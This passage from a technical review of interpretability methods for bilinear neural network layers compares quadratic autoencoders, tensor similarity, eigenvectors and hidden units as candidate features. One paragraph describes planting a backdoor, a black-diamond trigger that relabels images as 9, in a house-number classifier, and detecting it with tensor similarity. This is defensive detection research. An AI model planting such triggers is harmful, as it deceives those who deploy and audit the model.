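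They then compared trained autoencoders using only the weights. One score compares the complete maps from xxᵀ to its reconstruction, and it doesn't change if we reorder the latents or rotate them into one another. It was over 99% for autoencoders that started from different random weights. Another score matches the latents one to one and measures how much of their total overlap the best matching accounts for. It was only between 0.5 and 0.6 for autoencoders trained with different sparsity penalties.

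On the second score, an autoencoder compared with itself gets only 0.65 to 0.8, because its latents overlap with one another. Relative to that range, the latents of two autoencoders are fairly similar, though their complete maps are much more similar.

The complex-squaring pair shows how the two scores can come apart. Suppose one autoencoder has the latents (x₁² − x₂²)/√2 and √2x₁x₂. If we rotate this pair by 45 degrees, we get

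½(x₁² + 2x₁x₂ − x₂²) and ½(x₁² − 2x₁x₂ − x₂²).

Each of these is again a product of two linear functions, so they are valid latents. If we compare symmetrised matrices, the two autoencoders have identical maps and a global score of exactly 1, but the cosine similarity between any new latent and any old one has an absolute value of only 0.71. In wide layers with generic weights, hidden units must match if the layers compute identical functions. But those theorems require exact equality, so the latents may still differ even when global similarity is 99%.

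Dooms and colleagues (2026) test what happens when a latent can combine several squares. They compare three versions of the autoencoder, each with 8,192 latents, on the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model.

| Version | What each latent computes | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic | one hidden unit, which the theory treats as a single square | highest |
| Composite | a weighted sum of a few squares from a shared list | intermediate |
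| Quadratic | a weighted sum of any number of squares from the list | lowest |

The composite version has the same form as the sparse decomposition above. It has 16,384 hidden units but allows only 0.1% of the weights between units and latents to be nonzero, so a latent uses about 16 units on average. Five eigenvectors capture most of the typical composite latent. Without the sparsity constraint, most latents use nearly all the input dimensions. Dooms and colleagues conclude that low-dimensional structure doesn't emerge unless the autoencoder requires it. So the low dimension of the composite latents isn't by itself evidence that the language model computes with small subspaces.

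Individual latents agreed even less than in the 2025 paper. When autoencoders of the same version differed only in their sparsity penalty, their latents agreed by 15% to 50%. The global score was above 90% at similar levels of sparsity, and it stayed high between different versions of the autoencoder.

This global score has two problems, at least as the paper prints it. The formula compares two tables, each containing the inner products between one autoencoder's latents. Reordering an autoencoder's latents changes its table but not its function. And if each autoencoder had latents of equal size that barely overlapped, the tables would be almost identical even if the two sets of latents had nothing in common. The 2025 formula doesn't have these problems, so its 99% is better evidence that the autoencoders learn the same overall structure.

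This shared structure, which Dooms and colleagues describe as a stable input subspace, is a set of quadratic functions of the input. It lies in a space of 524,800 dimensions and is not a subspace of the 1,024 input directions. The autoencoders preserve the same quadratic functions but divide them into latents differently.

Dooms and Gauderis argue that consistency of the whole matters more than whether separate runs find the same latents. Adding or rotating quadratic latents gives quadratic functions that we can still analyse exactly, so they see no need to insist on one basis. Dooms and colleagues similarly suggest asking which decomposition is most interpretable among those that reconstruct the activations well, rather than which one is true.

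### What the latents look like

Dooms and colleagues examine a latent by calculating its eigenvectors, plotting activations along the three most important ones, and interpreting the shape that the activations form. One latent places the word "drug" between words for common addictions such as coffee, smoking and alcohol. Another responds to "in" with opposite signs depending on whether a time or a place follows. A separate direction for each group of words could reproduce parts of these patterns but wouldn't show how the groups relate.

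In the earlier paper, Dooms and Gauderis inspected about 50 candidate groups of latents. Most concepts lay mainly along straight lines, but about half the candidates had some additional curved or clustered structure, such as an off-centre circle formed by the first digits of years. Dooms and Gauderis chose their published examples by hand, but also showed four latents they hadn't selected. One of these responded both to words such as "world" and "global" and to words such as "believe" and "feel". They think these two groups share a subspace without a deeper connection. So using subspaces instead of directions doesn't guarantee that each one has a single meaning.

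The autoencoder learns to reconstruct the language model's activations. Unlike a decomposition of a bilinear MLP, its weights don't describe how the model computed them. Qwen's own MLPs have an activation function, so they aren't bilinear. Dooms and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether removing a latent changes the model's behaviour in the expected way.

The autoencoder also can't distinguish x from −x, because both give the same matrix xxᵀ. Losing the sign may matter for activations in general, but it doesn't matter for studying what a bilinear MLP without biases computes, since f(−x) = f(x) for such a layer.

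### Comparing layers without choosing a basis

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues don't have to choose directions, because their similarity score compares functions. They think the score shouldn't depend on whether a network implements a mechanism in one neuron or spreads it over many.

When the weight matrices of layers A and B are compared entry by entry, their cosine similarities are 0.83 for L, 0.83 for R and 0.74 for D, but the layers' tensor similarity is 1. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues can also calculate tensor similarity for networks with several layers by working through one layer at a time, using the inner products from the layer before.

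One of their experiments shows what a researcher can learn without a list of features. They gave their house-number classifier a backdoor, a hidden rule activated only by a particular trigger. In 10% of the training images, they placed a small black diamond in the upper right corner and changed the label to 9. Comparing outputs on ordinary images did not reveal the change, and neither did comparing the weight matrices. Tensor similarity detected it, and the single-output version traced it to the score for 9.

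The method still needs a choice of outputs to locate a change, and here those outputs were the class scores. Similarity scores also depend on the input coordinates unless they are exactly 1. In the simplest version of the similarity score, which compares the entries of the symmetrised tensors, x₁² and x₁² + x₂² have a similarity of 0.71. If we measure x₂ in units ten times as large, the similarity falls to 0.01, although neither function has changed.

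### The case for eigenvectors

One argument for treating eigenvectors as features is that the function determines them for a given output and choice of input coordinates, provided the eigenvalues are well separated. But the eigenvectors change with the output, so an eigenvector is more accurately described as a feature of an output than of the model.

If we rank the eigenvectors by the absolute value of their eigenvalues and keep only the top k terms, the error in the output is at most |λ_{k+1}| times the squared length of the input, even for inputs unlike anything in the training data. Pearce and colleagues hope that researchers could prove limits on a layer's outputs by measuring the weights that an explanation leaves out. This guarantee is a strong reason to use eigenvectors in a safety argument, whether or not they are meaningful, but a weaker reason to call them features, because a feature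 that matters in rare cases could have a small eigenvalue.

The absence of cross terms is the least convincing of the usual arguments for eigenvectors over a joint decomposition, because the shared squares in layers C and E have no cross terms either. Removing the cross term can also hide an interaction that the layer computes, such as x₁x₂.

Eigenvectors are also awkward to use in experiments on the network. Suppose we want to remove the term λ(v·x)² from output k and leave the other outputs alone. In general, no single weight or hidden unit corresponds to this term, so we would have to add a hidden unit that computes (v·x)² and feeds −λ times the result to output k. This changes the function as intended, but it doesn't test whether the original network has a part that computes this square.

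### The case for shared hidden units

Hidden units fit the idea of a reusable computation because a single unit can feed many outputs. They are also simple to remove from the network, as in Nema and colleagues' experiment with two interactions.

But reuse doesn't show that a unit has one meaning. A layer may use one unit for several unrelated computations because it has too few units to give each computation its own. If a layer represents more features than it has hidden units, as Sharkey feared, most features can't correspond to single units. The units could then determine the layer's computation exactly without having separate meanings, like the digits of a phone number.

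Hidden units also don't have to be perpendicular, which removes an obstacle to finding meaningful directions. But there is still no reason to expect each unit to match one pattern. Training could use fewer units by combining patterns that never occur together into a single unit, as it can with eigenvectors.

The value of a hidden unit doesn't depend on the inner product, which is an advantage over eigenvectors when there is no natural way to measure lengths. But to rank the hidden units or keep only the largest, we need a measure of size. In layer C, both hidden vectors have length 5, and both hidden units have output weights of the same size. If we measure x₂ in units twice as large, the second hidden unit becomes almost three times as large as the first, and if we measure x₂ in units half as large, it becomes about half as large as the first. A researcher could instead rank hidden units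 by their average contribution on a dataset, but the ranking would then depend on the data.

Evidence that a few neurons explain most of what an ordinary language model does in a particular task may not carry over to the hidden units of a bilinear layer. The ordinary model's activation function encourages computations to align with individual neurons during training, and this effect is weaker in a bilinear layer. In some bilinear layers, the hidden units can also be replaced with others without changing any output, which could turn an explanation that needs few units into one that needs many.

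A bilinear unit also has two input directions, l_h and r_h, where an ordinary neuron has one. Its activation can be large because l_h·x is large, r_h·x is large, or both, so we can't tell from evidence about ordinary neurons whether l_h, r_h or their product should count as the feature. A researcher would have to measure directly how many units a task needs in a trained bilinear layer. If the task needed far fewer units from the trained layer than from another layer that computes the same function, this would suggest that training favours particular units for a reason that can't be found from the function alone.

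### The case for subspaces and whole tensors

When the function doesn't determine the individual hidden units, it may still determine larger components. For the frequency pairs in modular addition, the function would determine the frequency, but the angle of any one unit would depend on the training run.

A researcher describing such a component has to report both the subspace and the computation inside it. Eigenvectors can still provide axes, as in the plots by Dooms and colleagues. Readers can ignore the exact direction of those axes and look at the shape.

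The harder problem is deciding how to separate the subspaces. In a layer that uses all its input dimensions, the full input space is perfectly stable but explains nothing. Smaller subspaces are more informative, but finding them requires assumptions. Dooms and colleagues found low-dimensional latents only after limiting how many squares each latent could use, and autoencoders trained with different penalties divided the same quadratic functions differently.

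The whole tensor avoids this problem because it includes everything the layer computes, so it is the right object for checking whether two layers are the same or whether an explanation leaves something out. But Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues' similarity score can't by itself explain a layer, because a layer and its copy score 1 whatever they compute.

Dooms and Gauderis compare quadratic latents to linear models, where researchers rarely worry about aligning bases because their tools work in any basis. This argument is good for calculations such as adding latents or comparing autoencoders, but less convincing for naming features, because a person has to look at particular latents or groups of them. Dooms and Gauderis's training method also depends on the choice of latents, since it penalizes each one separately for being active on many inputs. Rotating the trained latents into one another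 would leave the reconstruction the same but generally change the penalty.

### Does uniqueness show that a direction is meaningful?

It is easy to create a unique decomposition that nobody would call meaningful. For output 1 of layer E, completing the square gives

2x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂² = 2(x₁ + ½x₂)² + ½x₂².

If we always eliminate x₁ before x₂, the function determines a single result, which has no cross terms. But the directions depend on the order in which we happened to list the inputs, and neither square is one of the layer's two hidden units. The elimination rule makes the result unique, but we have no reason to think that the network follows that rule.

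The eigendecomposition has a better rule, that the directions must be perpendicular. Such directions don't depend on the order of the inputs, and they give the best approximation when the sum is truncated. The hidden units are unique under a different rule, that the sum should have no more products than the layer has units. The architecture offers some support for this rule, because the layer computes its outputs from that many products. Still, each result is unique only under its own rule, and the two rules usually give different directions for the same layer.

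Uniqueness isn't evidence that a direction is meaningful, because an untrained layer's directions are unique too. Before training, the weights of a layer like those in the TinyStories model are random numbers. By the theorems on generic identifiability, the layer's function determines its hidden units with probability one. The interaction matrix of a typical output has distinct eigenvalues, so its eigenvectors are also unique. None of these directions can represent something the layer has learned, because it hasn't been trained.

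Researchers therefore need to look for properties that random weights don't have. Pearce and colleagues did this for the not-good feature by plotting its eigenvalues next to those of a random symmetric matrix whose entries had the same spread. The two largest eigenvalues stood out from the rest. This suggests that training produced a strong interaction in the plane of their eigenvectors, which uniqueness alone couldn't have shown. The comparison doesn't determine which directions in that plane to call features.

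A lack of uniqueness is more informative. If we can replace a hidden unit with a different one and get the same output for every input, then the layer's function can't give the original unit a special meaning. The unit could still have one if the inputs favour its direction, as in Sharkey's proposal to look for independent components, or if a later layer uses that direction separately from the others. A researcher who relies on such evidence has to present it, because the layer's weights aren't enough.

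To choose between eigenvectors and shared components, a researcher would need to test both on the same trained layer. Pearce and colleagues don't compare the eigenvectors of all the outputs with a smaller set of shared components. A fair comparison should give both descriptions the same number of parameters. In a TinyStories layer, an eigenvector and its eigenvalue take 513 numbers, so a description with as many parameters as the layer's 3.1 million weights could include about 6,100 eigenvectors, or 12 for each output coordinate.

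The trained hidden units would reproduce the layer exactly within this budget, so a researcher would also have to test smaller budgets, where both descriptions are approximate. Comparing the accuracy of their outputs on ordinary text and unusual inputs would show which description is more efficient. To find which has more meaningful components, the researcher could label each component using one set of texts, then check whether the label predicts the component's activity on new texts and the effect of removing it. Running the same test on an untrained layer would show how often a label seems to work by chance.
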